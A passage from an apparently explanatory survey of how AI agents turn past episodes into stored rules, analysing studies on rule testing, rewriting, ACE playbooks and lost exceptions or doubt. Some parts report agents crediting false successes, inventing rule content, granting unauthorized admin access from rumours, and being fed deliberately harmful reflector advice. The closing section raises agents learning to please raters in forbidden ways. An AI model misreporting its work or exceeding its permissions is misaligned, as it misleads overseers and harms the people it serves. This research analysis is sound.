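This averaging also handles exceptions poorly. Advice to look near the sink first in cleaning tasks helped in some batches and hurt in others, so its average was near zero and the program dropped it. FGSE would search for a condition that separated the cases where the advice helped from those where it hurt. At the returns desk, an edit adding "except opened software" would gain nothing in batches without software. If it gained 20 points in one batch out of ten, its average would be about 2, and a minor convenience that gained 5 points in every batch would rank above it.

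### Invented test cases

A model can also invent a test. *Active Dreaming Memory* (Vali) describes an agent that groups similar failures and writes a rule for each group. A model then makes up a new situation, called a dream, and the agent applies the rule to it in a simulator. If the agent succeeds, it stores the rule.

The model is told to invent a situation, or "dream", where the rule *should* apply, so this is closer to testing the rule on one new case than to searching for counterexamples. For "Approve returns within 30 days", the model might invent a customer returning a coat, and the rule would pass. A dream can still expose an overly broad rule by luck. For example, the agent rejected a rule about combining database tables, "Always use LEFT JOIN instead of INNER JOIN", because the invented task needed only the rows that matched in both tables.

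In 100 consolidation events, the method rejected 35% of the candidate rules, and incorrect rules got through 4.2% of the time. When a model reflected on the failure without simulating anything, it rejected 12% of the candidates, and incorrect rules got through 18% of the time. These results suggest that even one simulated case is better than reflection alone.

But this is a preprint by a single author, and its figures don't fit together well. For example, one table lists overly broad rules as 8% of failures, while the overall rate of incorrect rules is 4.2%. The text says that failures seen fewer than three times don't form a group, although the stated minimum is two. Vali also reports that 15% of failure patterns were too rare to produce a rule. The method learns only from failures, so it would have nothing to learn from at the returns desk.

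### Exceptions that testing can miss

FGSE depends on a verifier, and many tasks don't have one. A program can check whether a booking exists, but it is harder to check whether an agent explained a refusal kindly or was right to ask a colleague. Replacing the verifier with a language model's judgement raised the share of harmful rules from 3.6% to 9.4%, nearly as high as the share without the falsification probes. Execute-Distill-Verify and the batch method can work without a program that can identify the right answer, but their evidence is weaker.

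A verifier can also measure the wrong thing. If the shop's program counts a return as successful whenever the customer receives a refund, "Approve returns within 30 days" will pass every boundary case, and more probes would only make the shop more confident in a bad rule.

Probes can also miss the same exceptions as the rule when one model writes both. If a model left the packaging out of a rule because it failed to identify packaging as relevant, it probably won't write a probe about packaging. In Vali's system, the same model writes the rule and the scenario. FGSE uses archived tasks as well as generated ones, and its verifier filters out generated tasks it can't score. This ensures that the generated tasks have checkable answers, but not that the tasks cover the important exceptions.

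Using different models for different roles should help, though the evidence is modest. Zhu and colleagues also ran their method with one model in every role. The best single-model version completed 87.1% of the retail tasks the agent had seen before, compared with 88.6% when different models filled the roles. They note that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of which model had which role.

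Tang and colleagues state that even their stricter gate guarantees a low failure rate only for cases like the probes. If the guaranteed rate is 5%, and the probability of any kind of case differs by up to 20 percentage points between the probes and the agent's actual work, the failure rate at work could be as high as 25%. If a shop's probes never include scratched gift cards, the test doesn't show how the rule handles them, however many other boundary cases it has passed.

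This is why FGSE keeps checking rules after storing them. Each rule has a running score for how often its expected effect fails to occur, and the program stops retrieving the rule when the score gets too high. Stored rules failed in this way in 10.6% of uses without this monitoring and 3.1% with it. But the monitoring can only help after the agent has made some mistakes and someone or something has noticed them.

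Regression probes are past tasks that the agent solved, so an agent that deletes its episodes after writing rules has fewer cases to test the next rule on. If the shop deletes its records of the three refusals, a later rule could allow opened software again and still pass the tests.

### What the tests cost

Testing one candidate rule in FGSE takes 40 probes. The program runs each probe with and without the rule, which makes 80 runs, or 40 if it already has the results without the rule. The agent can propose up to three rules after each episode, and a narrowed rule needs a new set of tests. The reported experiments took about 555,000 calls to language models and 841,000 calls to verifiers.

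Suppose that each run at the returns desk uses 2,000 tokens. Testing a candidate rule over 40 runs then takes 80,000 tokens. If the shop keeps 104 of every 380 candidates, as in the run described earlier, it uses about 290,000 tokens for each rule it stores. With about that many tokens, the agent could reread all 50 episodes for each of three customers, or retrieve three episodes for each of about 49 customers. A rule that the agent uses every day soon saves more tokens than its tests used, but a rule that it needs twice a year may not.

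Some tests also need a safe place to run. The shop can't send out real refunds to find out whether a rule is too generous, so someone has to build a simulated shop and update it when the policy changes. The review in Execute-Distill-Verify doesn't need a simulation, and it added only about 6% to the tokens used to build the memory. However, making four attempts at each task had already raised that total.

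A shop with a limited budget could save its most thorough tests for rules that involve spending money or permitting something. If a rule that only saves time is too broad, the shop can find out while using it.

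## Does the harm come from abstracting or from repeated rewriting?

A gate tests a rule when it enters memory, but a model that later rewrites the store can drop an exception the rule needed to pass the test. Either repeated rewriting or abstraction itself could explain why rules get worse as consolidation continues, and the two call for different remedies. If rewriting is the cause, an agent can keep compact rules and developers only need to change how it updates them. If abstraction is the cause, the details are lost the first time a model turns episodes into a rule, so no update procedure can restore them and the agent needs to keep the episodes.

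Repeated rewriting could do harm even if the model is usually careful. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping "except opened software" from the shop's rule, and nothing ever restores it. The exception has a 61% chance of remaining after 50 rewrites (0.99⁵⁰) and a 2% chance after 400.

### One pass or a stream of updates

Zhang and colleagues kept the episodes the same and varied how the model turned them into rules. For ALFWorld, they used 128 expert demonstrations of each of six types of household task. In one condition, the model processed all the demonstrations in a single pass. In another, it received the same demonstrations in batches and updated its rules after each batch. The rules updated in batches scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower. Every demonstration was correct, so bad episodes can't explain the difference.

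The single pass also did better on the 19 puzzles described earlier. In the original run, its rules still worked after 50 refresh rounds. The model probably had the whole pool in view each time. If so, repetition may do little harm when the model can still use the evidence to correct mistakes.

Starting with good rules didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote rules for each type of household task, and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then kept updating them from the same episodes. Three Qwen models used the rules at various points, and the rules became less useful to all three, sometimes much less useful from one check to the next. Because GPT-5-nano made all the updates, the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated rewriting from that of using a weaker model. Having GPT-5.4 update its own rules would have been a cleaner test.

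An agent at work can't process all its episodes in one pass, because new ones keep arriving. It could keep the old episodes and rebuild its rules from scratch, but each rebuild would take more reading than the last. If the shop rebuilt its rules after every 8 returns, the model would have read 10,200 episodes, counting repeats, by the time the shop reached 400 returns, compared with 400 if it read each one once.

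### Which episodes the model reads together

Rules were also better when the model consolidated each type of household task separately instead of all six together. With streamed updates, batches that mixed types led to worse rules than batches of a single type. On a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared rules written from the current task alone with rules written from all the tasks so far. The combined rules scored 203 points lower in total.

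This is the opposite of the penguin result, where McClelland and colleagues' network learned best from mixed facts. A language model reads the whole batch and writes a few sentences about it. If the batch contains several kinds of task, the model may write one sentence that covers them all.

Models can sort episodes correctly if they see enough examples. On ARC-AGI Stream, an agent that managed its own memory stored puzzles from all six families only after seeing 568 examples. When it had to write rules after every 8 puzzles, it often merged puzzles from different families. A batch of 8 contains only one or two puzzles from each family on average, while a batch of 32 contains about five.

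Under forced consolidation, GPT-5.4's final accuracy rose with batch size, from 43.2% when it updated its rules after every puzzle to 47.8% with batches of 8 and 59.0% with batches of 32. Agents that could choose whether to consolidate also did so more often with larger batches, using 183 of 400 examples with batches of 32 and 74 with batches of 8. But going from batches of 1 to batches of 32 also cuts the number of updates from 400 to about 13, so the improvement could come from better grouping, less rewriting or both.

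At the returns desk, the model could see the three software refusals together if it waited for all 50 returns before writing its rules. If it updated its rules after every return, it would see each refusal separately, with "Approve returns within 30 days" already among its stored rules.

### Taking the update apart

An update can go wrong in three ways:

- The model may leave something out when it first writes a rule.
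- It may read earlier rules while writing new ones and carry over their mistakes.
- It may damage a stored rule by editing it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and limiting what it could see or change during an update. This was its accuracy after 400 puzzles, with one puzzle per update:

| Procedure | Can the model see earlier rules? | What it can do to the store | Accuracy |
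|---|---|---|---|
| In-place rewriting | Yes | Add, edit and delete | 43.2% |
| Append-only | Yes | Add | 50.0% |
| Additions and deletions | Yes | Add and delete | 64.0% |
| Append-only, earlier rules hidden | No | Add | 70.0% |
| Original episodes | There are none | No consolidation | 76.6% |

The append-only procedure preserves the wording of every rule, and accuracy is 6.8 points higher than with in-place rewriting. But it also keeps the bad rules. When the model can delete rules as well as add them, accuracy rises by another 14 points. This version differs from the one in the first row only in that the model can't edit a rule in place, so the 20.8-point gap between them is the cleanest estimate of the damage from editing.

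Hiding the earlier rules from the model raises the accuracy of the append-only version from 50% to 70%. The model can no longer base a new rule on a faulty old one, but it also can't check whether a new rule repeats an old one. Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step. However, its effect of 20.8 points is only 0.8 points larger than the effect of seeing earlier rules, and each of the 50 puzzles in the test counted for two points.

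Because the model made no edits and saw no earlier rules, the last 6.6 points should be what it lost when it first wrote the rules. However, the 76.6% score is for episodes with solutions in code. Episodes with solutions in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the fourth row. If the rules in that row were mostly prose, writing them may have lost very little that prose could have kept.

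Those rules were also hardly abstract, because the model saw one puzzle at a time and none of its earlier rules. It could only write notes on individual puzzles, which are closer to summarised logs than to rules drawn from many episodes. The high score therefore isn't evidence that abstraction is safe.

Batches of 8 are a better test of abstraction, because the model can look for what several puzzles have in common. With earlier rules hidden, accuracy was 52% after 100 puzzles and 56% after 200. The store then outgrew the context window, because the model couldn't avoid duplicates and wrote nearly five times as many entries as when it could see its rules. The model had never edited a rule or seen an earlier one, yet even the 56% accuracy was 14 points lower than with episodes in ordinary language and 21 points lower than with episodes in code. The extra entries may explain some of that gap,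 but turning a mixed batch into rules probably explains much of it.

With batches of 8, hiding the earlier rules no longer helped. With the earlier rules visible, the model scored 60% after 100 puzzles and 58% after 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier rules both mislead the model and help it place new material. With 50 updates instead of 400, a mistake has fewer chances to spread.

The first and last rows of the table are averages of ten runs, but the paper reports no variation for the middle three, which are probably single runs. The difference between 43.2% and 50% would mean little by itself, because accuracy with in-place rewriting had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The pattern across settings is more convincing. The append-only version beat in-place rewriting in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered two batch sizes, forced and free consolidation, and three points in the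 stream. The version with additions and deletions was ahead at the end of the stream in all four settings, by 11 to 24 points.

Abstracting and repeated rewriting therefore both seem to cause some of the harm. Frequent updates add a large loss that a better procedure can avoid, but rules written from mixed batches can be worse than the episodes even before any updates. Compact rules are worth keeping only if the model can also write a good first version.

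Banning edits wouldn't necessarily protect an exception, either. A model that can only add and delete rules could delete "Approve returns within 30 days, except opened software" and add "Approve returns within 30 days", which has the same result as a bad edit. The ablation suggests that GPT-5.4 did less damage when limited to these two operations, but nothing in the procedure prevented it from replacing a rule this way.

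Changing the instructions to the model that reads the rules recovers some of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and reflection, to improve the prompt for a model reading a store of rules that had deteriorated over ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the rules were as faulty as before. The winning prompt told the model to treat them as tentative hints, so it relied on them less.

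### ACE and itemised updates

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, a different group, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), had already designed a memory to avoid repeated rewriting. They named two problems. The first, brevity bias, is the tendency of prompt-optimisation methods to settle on short, generic instructions. They cited work on generating software tests in which the process kept producing near-identical advice along the lines of "write tests that check the methods work". The second, context collapse, happens when a model rewrites its whole accumulated memory and suddenly produces a much shorter and less informative text.

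Their example of collapse comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld:

| Memory | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| After 60 updates | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| After one more update | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

A single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, and the agent then performed worse than it did with no memory. This one case shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how often. Before the rewrite, the 18,000-token text had raised the agent's accuracy by only three points.

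ACE, their alternative, divides the work among three roles. A generator attempts tasks, a reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries for a playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges the new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. The model therefore never has to reproduce the whole playbook to change one line. If the shop's playbook had an entry for opened software, adding a lesson about gift cards would not change that entry.

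Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested ACE without these itemised updates. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed 63.7% of AppWorld's normal test tasks without memory, 67.3% with ACE but without itemised updates, and 76.2% with the full method. About 70% of the improvement depended on how the program updated the playbook.

Repeated passes over the same tasks also helped. ACE averaged 56.8% across four AppWorld measures after one pass through the 90 training tasks, and 59.4% when allowed up to five. Five passes can involve up to 450 updates, so a long series of updates doesn't necessarily ruin a memory.

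Itemised updates also limited the damage from bad lessons. On a task of labelling figures in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%. When the researchers told the reflector to give harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%. It fell below the original 70.7% only when the reflector gave harmful advice at every step.

In Zhang and colleagues' later tests, ACE declined too. On AppWorld with GPT-5.4-Mini, its score after 400 steps was 50 points below its peak, the largest fall among the seven memory systems they compared. With Claude Sonnet 5, the fall was 10 points. On WebShop, the score fell 17.6 points with GPT-5.4-Mini and 7.6 with Claude Sonnet 5. Measuring from the peak exaggerates a decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so even a stable memory would seem to get worse. This could explain much of the 7.6-point and 10-point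 falls, but not much of the 50-point fall.

ACE's design leaves two of the three sources of error in place. The reflector can still write a lesson that is too broad, and the generator uses the existing playbook, so old advice affects the attempts that produce new lessons. ACE also depends on feedback. When it learned the financial task as it went along, without correct answers, its itemised updates preserved unhelpful advice, and its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 70.7% without memory.

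A playbook can also be the wrong place to look for a fact. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE on several kinds of task with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ACE scored 97.8% on household tasks and 91.9% on simulated science, where advice about methods is useful. On questions about past conversations, it answered none of the answerable ones correctly, and it scored 100% on the unanswerable ones because it so often declined to reply. An agent with such a memory might know how to handle returns but not whether a particular customer had opened the package.

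A longer playbook is not always better, either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as arithmetic games with one fixed strategy, may need only a single rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's workflow as one of many possible procedures and lets an agent develop its own. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the paper claims that its method favours neither short nor long contexts.

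### Protecting what the agent has already learned

Zeng and colleagues' system, Hippocam, lets a model rewrite its memory repeatedly but gives it different instructions for the narrative of what the agent did and for knowledge of what turned out to be true. Each time the model consolidates older history, it makes the narrative less detailed. It must keep every identifying detail and relation in established knowledge, and the prompt states that "nothing is shortened out of it". The model may still merge identical items or revise an item when new information arrives.

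For the shop, "I handled 50 returns, including three for opened software" could become "I handled returns", but "The shop refuses opened software" would have to stay as it is. Hippocam also keeps the original messages beneath each summary, and the agent can open them one level at a time.

Zeng and colleagues followed items of stored knowledge from one consolidation to the next while the agent chose among 50 software tools. They counted 3,086 such steps. Items the agent hadn't visibly used in between stayed unchanged 95.8% of the time. The model rewrote them 3.1% of the time and dropped them 0.1% of the time. When the agent had used an item and chosen the right tool, the model added information to the item 28.4% of the time and rewrote it 14.3% of the time, but never dropped it.

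These are good rates for one consolidation, but the changes accumulate. If a model rewrites 3.1% of unused items each time, and every item is equally likely to be changed, it will have rewritten 47% of them at least once after 20 consolidations. "Rewritten" includes harmless rewording and merging as well as trimming, so the figure doesn't show how many conditions disappeared. Items without detected use were less stable in household tasks, where only 63% stayed unchanged from one consolidation to the next, and in simulated science, where 59% did.

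The model may not follow the instruction, and Hippocam sometimes lost updates during consolidation despite it. The original messages serve as a backup. In a test where facts changed over a long text, accuracy fell from 41% to 27% when the agent couldn't reopen them.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test Hippocam without the rule against shortening, so the rule's own contribution is unknown. They did substitute ACE's playbook generation for the whole step that consolidates older history. On household tasks, success fell from 100% to 97.8%, and the average number of actions rose from 8.1 to 9.0. A plain summary also achieved 100%, with an average of 9.7 actions. These tasks were too easy to distinguish the methods well, and every result comes from a single run.

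Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, remove the language model from consolidation. Their system keeps a log of events that it never edits, and an ordinary program counts outcomes for each combination of skill, object and setting. In their example, a robot fails three times to lift a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds 12 times with 25. The program stores a recommendation of 25 newtons, along with the number of observations, a confidence score and a pointer to a supporting event.

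The program updates this entry in place, but that does no harm because each new count includes the earlier ones. In a test with 1,000 simulated attempts, 800 of them successful, it recorded a success rate of exactly 80%. Running the program again or shuffling the events gave the same result. A model summarising the same events in two different orders, however, could easily write two different rules.

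The "identity" in the title is a narrow technical property. A certified robot has a file that lists its approved components and policies, and a short code calculated from that file changes if the file changes. The facts the robot learns are outside the file, so learning them doesn't change the code. They can still change the robot's behaviour, as Qin and colleagues intend.

They also simulated 1,000 decisions about whether to attempt a grasp. A robot that used the stored success rates made about 80% fewer unproductive attempts than one that tried everything. It skipped objects that it usually failed to lift, so it also missed about 68 successful grasps per 1,000 decisions, calculated from the reported averages. The simulation shows that the stored rates can guide decisions, but it includes no comparison with rules written by a language model and no data from working robots.

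If a program counted the shop's 50 returns by type of item and state of the packaging, it would show that the agent had approved all 47 ordinary returns and none of the 3 returns of opened software. The exception would remain in the counts after any number of updates. But if the developers had the program count only by days since purchase, it would show a 94% approval rate within 30 days and hide the exception, just as the short rule does. Developers have to decide in advance which details matter and record them in a form that a program can read.

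The method also leaves out lessons that exist only as free text. Qin and colleagues suggest that a language model could write these later, with a person approving each one before the agent sees it. Counting could not produce the exception "unless the customer could have kept what they paid for", because the shop's records don't include reasons.

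## What gets lost or added when an episode becomes a rule

A test score can show that an agent does worse with its rules, but not what is wrong with them. To find out, someone has to compare the rules with the episodes they came from. A rule may have lost a condition or an exception, as in the returns desk example. It may also leave out doubt expressed at the time, or describe something that never happened.

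### Comparing updates with their episodes

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, hired three annotators to make this comparison. The agents started with an empty memory and learned only from failures. The researchers gave each model tasks that it had already failed three times. When it failed again, it reflected on what had gone wrong and updated its memory. It received neither a verifier's verdict nor correct solutions, so it could mistake a failure for a success.

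The annotators saw the task, the failed episode, the model's reflection and the resulting change to the memory. They looked for four errors and could mark several in one update:

| Error | What happens | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The model credits a step that contributed to the failure | 20–44% |
| Misattribution | The model overlooks the real cause or makes one up | 25–53% |
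| Distortion | A claim loses its conditions or becomes more certain than the evidence allows | 20–35% |
| Harmful guidance | A wrong conclusion becomes an instruction that can cause more failures | 23–43% |

The ranges cover 11 combinations of model, memory system and type of task (household chores, customer service and online shopping). In 10 of the 11, models misread episodes (misattribution) more often than they distorted what they had learned from them. This may be partly because the models had no correct solutions to learn from. With correct solutions, there is less to misread, so distortion might account for more of the errors.

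Zhao and colleagues don't report how many updates the annotators read or how often they agreed. The customer-service percentages look like fractions of about 40 updates per combination (35.1%, for example, is 13 out of 37). With samples that small, a difference of a few percentage points between two memory systems could easily be due to chance.

### Lost conditions

One of the distorted rules comes from WebShop, the simulated online shop. An agent on a page of search results has to click "Back to Search" before it can start a new search. One agent skipped this step and got an error message. Its reflection described the requirement correctly, but the rule it stored dropped the condition "before a new search" and said that the action on a results page must always be "Back to Search". An agent that followed this rule literally could never open a product or buy one.

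A rule that doesn't say when it applies can interfere with similar tasks. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano consolidate episodes of the first type only, and took snapshots of the memory after 1, 20, 50 and 100 rounds. The model's rules interfered more with the cleaning tasks as it completed more rounds. Advice to find the object, pick it up and put it down leaves out the cleaning step that those tasks require.

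Zhang and colleagues estimated how common overly broad rules are by having a language model label every rule in their comparison on 15 ScienceWorld tasks. Memory that combined all the tasks so far accumulated overly broad rules at about five times the rate of memory written from the current task alone, and useless rules at about 20 times the rate. Both gaps widened as the agent moved through the tasks. These ratios depend on how accurately the model labels broad rules. It could easily mislabel a broad rule such as "Approve returns within 30 days" as precise because the rule contains a specific number.

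A rule can also lose its conditions when a model merges episodes that need different ones. The researchers could count such mixtures on ARC-AGI Stream without a judge. When the model had to consolidate after every 8 puzzles, each rule combined an average of 1.20 puzzle families, compared with 1.06 when the model could choose whether to consolidate. If no rule combined more than two families, about a fifth of the rules from forced consolidation were mixtures.

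In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended up with a single rule. The rule was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. It included no condition for when to apply it. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. The model solved all ten test grids without memory, but with the rule in its context window, it wrote a program that failed on all ten.

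An agent may apply a rule even when the rule's stated condition isn't met. After another run of 250 puzzles, the memory contained two rules, both about keeping the objects whose shape occurs most often. One had a section on when to use it, which described puzzles of that kind. The model still applied it to a puzzle that required keeping the largest object, and its score fell from ten grids out of ten to two. The memory had no rules for the other five families, so this rule was the closest guidance available.

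### Deleting one routine

Removing a rule is a better test of whether it does harm than reading it. Zhang and colleagues removed the WebShop routine about clicking to the next page and showed that it had lowered the pass rate. An agent that keeps browsing and never buys anything scores zero in WebShop.

Agent Workflow Memory had derived the routines from 128 demonstrations, all of which ended with a purchase that matched the request perfectly, so the endless clicking didn't come from failed episodes. Perhaps some of the demonstrations included a look at a second page, and the routine kept the click but not the condition for stopping. The test shows that one routine in one memory did harm, but not how many others would have failed it.

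### Lost exceptions

Zhang and colleagues also traced one rule through a series of rewrites. GPT-5.4 had written it for puzzles in which a frame encloses some of the objects. In every version, the usual procedure was to erase the frame and everything outside it, and to leave the objects inside unchanged. The special case was different each time:

| Version | Special case |
|---|---|
| First | Some puzzles also require mirroring the objects inside the frame |
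| Intermediate | Some puzzles also require giving them all one colour |
| Last | Some puzzles also require moving them all by the same distance |

The main procedure stayed almost word for word the same, while each new special case replaced the previous one. An agent following the last version leaves the objects in place unless the examples show a shift, which is wrong for a puzzle that requires mirroring. All three versions have one special case, so someone who saw only the last version would have no reason to think anything was missing. One worked example can't show how often such replacements happen, but it fits the earlier explanation of why exceptions get lost.

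A whole memory can lose variety in the same way. In the household experiment where GPT-5-nano kept updating rules from GPT-5.4, the memory held 42 rules after 20 rounds, and each covered something different. One was a warning that an object already at its destination may still need cleaning, heating or cooling. After 200 rounds the memory held 38 rules, most of which overlapped and two of which were identical. A keyword search found that 33 mentioned searching room by room, 28 handling several objects and 22 the desk lamp.

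The two smaller Qwen models each completed 15 of 48 tasks without memory and 35 with the rules from round 20. With the rules from round 200, they completed 15 and 16. The number of rules had barely changed between those rounds, so a developer who tracked only the memory's size would have missed the decline.

### Overfitting to a narrow stream

Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly gave a model puzzles from only one family. It still solved exact repetitions of those puzzles but failed on simple variations from the same family. Such narrow experience may fill a rule with details about particular puzzles, but it can also make the rule vaguer.

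In one case, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing a single puzzle, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. The last version was an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". This wording is more general, since it could also refer to height or position, but it no longer mentions size, which the puzzle depended on. At the returns desk, the equivalent would be to replace "within 30 days" with "within the relevant limit".

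### Lost doubt

A stored statement can be worded more confidently than its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied this with facts about a person, where it is easier to measure than with rules about tasks. In one example, an agent controls access to resources, and its users are viewers, editors, admins or owners, from least to most access. Alice is a viewer, but someone mentions, between remarks about a broken coffee machine, that she "made admin last Friday". The memory product mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from conversations, turned this into "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

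Kwon tried five wordings of the remark with mem0 and a similar product, LangMem. Both stored all five as plain facts and left out the speaker and the casual setting, which are reasons for doubt. None of the five wordings contained a word such as "probably", so the products did not remove any doubt that the speaker had expressed.

A smaller test with a third product, Zep, is better evidence about expressed doubt. Zep stored the claim as a plain fact in none of 12 cases when told that someone was "probably" an admin, but in 11 of 12 when told of a rumour that someone had become one. Zep also keeps the original message, so someone could still trace the stored fact back to the rumour.

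To see whether the wording affected decisions, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's context window. This is how often three of the five models granted access that Alice shouldn't have had:

| What the agent read | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with a forged official source | 81% | 81% | 81% |
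| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| The claim was recorded but never verified | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests, because the models granted everything an admin may open and refused only what requires an owner. "Probably" and "never verified" made a large difference, but for most models "reportedly" made little or none, so storing the word would have been little better than leaving it out. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, discounted rumours and reports almost completely.

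This can happen even when no one lies. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but later lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products recorded it and the agent never granted her too much access. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the promotion as a fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Kwon concludes that the stored fact shows no sign of its age, but this is only partly right, since mem0's version included a date. LangMem stored the statement that Alice "was promoted to admin last week", which becomes more misleading as time passes.

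The most direct remedy was to change the instructions for extracting facts. Kwon told the model to keep any hedge, attribution or indication of time, and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. With rumours, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised the share of requests the agent referred to someone else from 35% to 70%. The agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start.

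Warnings added afterwards worked less well. A label such as "unverified" beside a plain fact had little effect on some models. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the agents from wrongly granting requests, but they then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Giving them a staff directory to check solved both problems in a small test with three models. The directory was always right by design, so the result may not hold if the second source, like the memory, is out of date.

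Kwon built all these scenarios by hand and knew the right decision in each, so the study didn't need a model as judge. The scenarios show that the loss can happen, but not how often it does in real conversations. At a returns desk, the same change could turn a customer's remark, "My neighbour said you took back her opened software", into the policy "The shop accepts opened software", and a later agent would have no reason to question it.

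### Invented content

Some rules describe things that aren't in any episode. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts at puzzles as well as its successful ones, hoping it would use the failures to remove bad rules. Instead, it wrote a detailed rule for "glyph-like objects" in which some strokes had to move sideways. None of the six puzzle families includes such a puzzle. The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. Two of the five rules left at the end of the run described this imaginary type of puzzle.

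A model can invent part of a rule even when the episodes are correct. In a different run, every puzzle came with its correct solution, but GPT-5.4's rule about frames included a step that no frame puzzle required. The step was to look for objects with the same shape inside and outside the frame, and then mark the ones inside. It combined operations from two other puzzle families.

A model can also write a lesson about a success that didn't happen. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one household agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It used most of its steps searching all ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and looked for the lamp until it ran out of steps. The stored lesson credited this way of searching the containers with finding the statue and recommended always finishing one type of container before starting another.

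In another case, a customer-service agent failed to help someone find a phone setting, then stored the rule that it should transfer a customer to a human colleague after three unsuccessful explanations. The agent invented the number three, since a single failure gives no reason to set the limit there. It later followed this rule and transferred two other customers while there were still repairs to try. One of them was confused only because the agent had described internal commands as if they were items in the phone's menu. Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun the conversations without the rule, so they can't tell whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

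### What a reader can tell from the rule alone

The annotators had the episodes in front of them, but a shop manager checking a page of rules usually would not. Some errors are visible without the episodes:

| Change | Example | Visible in the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Always go back from a results page | Sometimes, to a reader who knows the task |
| Lost exception | The frame rule without mirroring | Rarely, because the rule looks complete |
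| Lost doubt | Alice was promoted to admin | No |
| Invented content | Strokes that move sideways | Sometimes, to a reader who knows which tasks exist |

Anyone who has shopped online would notice that an agent has to be able to open a product. The error in "Approve returns within 30 days" is harder to see because many shops have that policy. A manager who knows the policy on opened software would notice the missing exception, but a new employee would not. In both cases, readers find the error by comparing the rule with what they already know, so they can't find missing conditions or exceptions that they don't know about.

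Lost doubt is the hardest change to detect, because a sentence looks more reliable without its hedge. To notice the loss, a reader needs the original message, or at least a note of who said it and when. Invented content can look equally convincing. The rule about strokes, for example, had seven numbered steps and a description of when to use it. The quickest way to check a rule is to look for a stored episode that supports it.

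Rules that are merely useless are the easiest to find. After 200 puzzles, the first entry in GPT-5-mini's memory was advice to copy the grid before changing it. The advice is sensible in almost any program of this kind but doesn't help solve any particular puzzle.

A language model that judges rules without their episodes has the same limits as a human reader, and it may not know the shop's policy either. Annotators could measure how much the episodes add by labeling each rule twice, first by itself and then beside its episodes. The difference between the two sets of labels would show how many errors a manager who reads only the rules is likely to miss.

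### Correct rules that still don't transfer

Rules may not help with new tasks even if every error is found. After each update, Zhao and colleagues had the agent retry the task it had failed and separately tested it on new tasks. On four websites, agents using ReasoningBank succeeded in 3.5% to 15.4% of the retries, depending on the model and the site. Most did no better on new tasks than before they had any memory. One Qwen model succeeded in 11% of its retries on a discussion forum, but the number of new forum tasks it completed fell from 15 out of 27 to 13.

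Some of the repairs may have been luck. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row (0.9⁴), and still has a 10% chance of succeeding on the fifth attempt. The rules may therefore have repaired fewer failures than the retries suggest, which would make the gap between repairing old failures and solving new tasks smaller than it looks.

Zhao and colleagues then removed every entry that people couldn't verify as correct. This modestly improved the agents' success at retrying old failures in all five combinations of model, memory system and type of task. But in four of the five, the final score on new tasks was no higher than with no memory. The researchers found that the remaining entries were correct but too narrow, because they were still tied to particular steps and circumstances of the original tasks.

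Zhao and colleagues found that agents improved more on new tasks after learning from successful episodes than after learning from failures, even when the agents that learned from failures received feedback from a verifier or could investigate further. They suggest that this is because failures show only what went wrong and not how useful actions fit together. But they took the successful episodes from tasks that the model had already solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had never solved. Easier tasks may also produce clearer lessons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of success from the effect of difficulty.

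## Does compression change the norms an agent follows?

The rules an agent learns from successful episodes depend on how success is measured. If a shop measures success by customer ratings, its agent may learn to please customers in ways the shop forbids. Such a rule can describe the episodes accurately and still lead the agent to break a norm.

### From what worked to what the agent should do

Suppose customers at the returns desk rate each conversation from 1 to 5. The 47 customers whose returns the agent approved give an average of 4.8, and the 3 it refused give a 1 each. A model can get from this record to an instruction in three steps:

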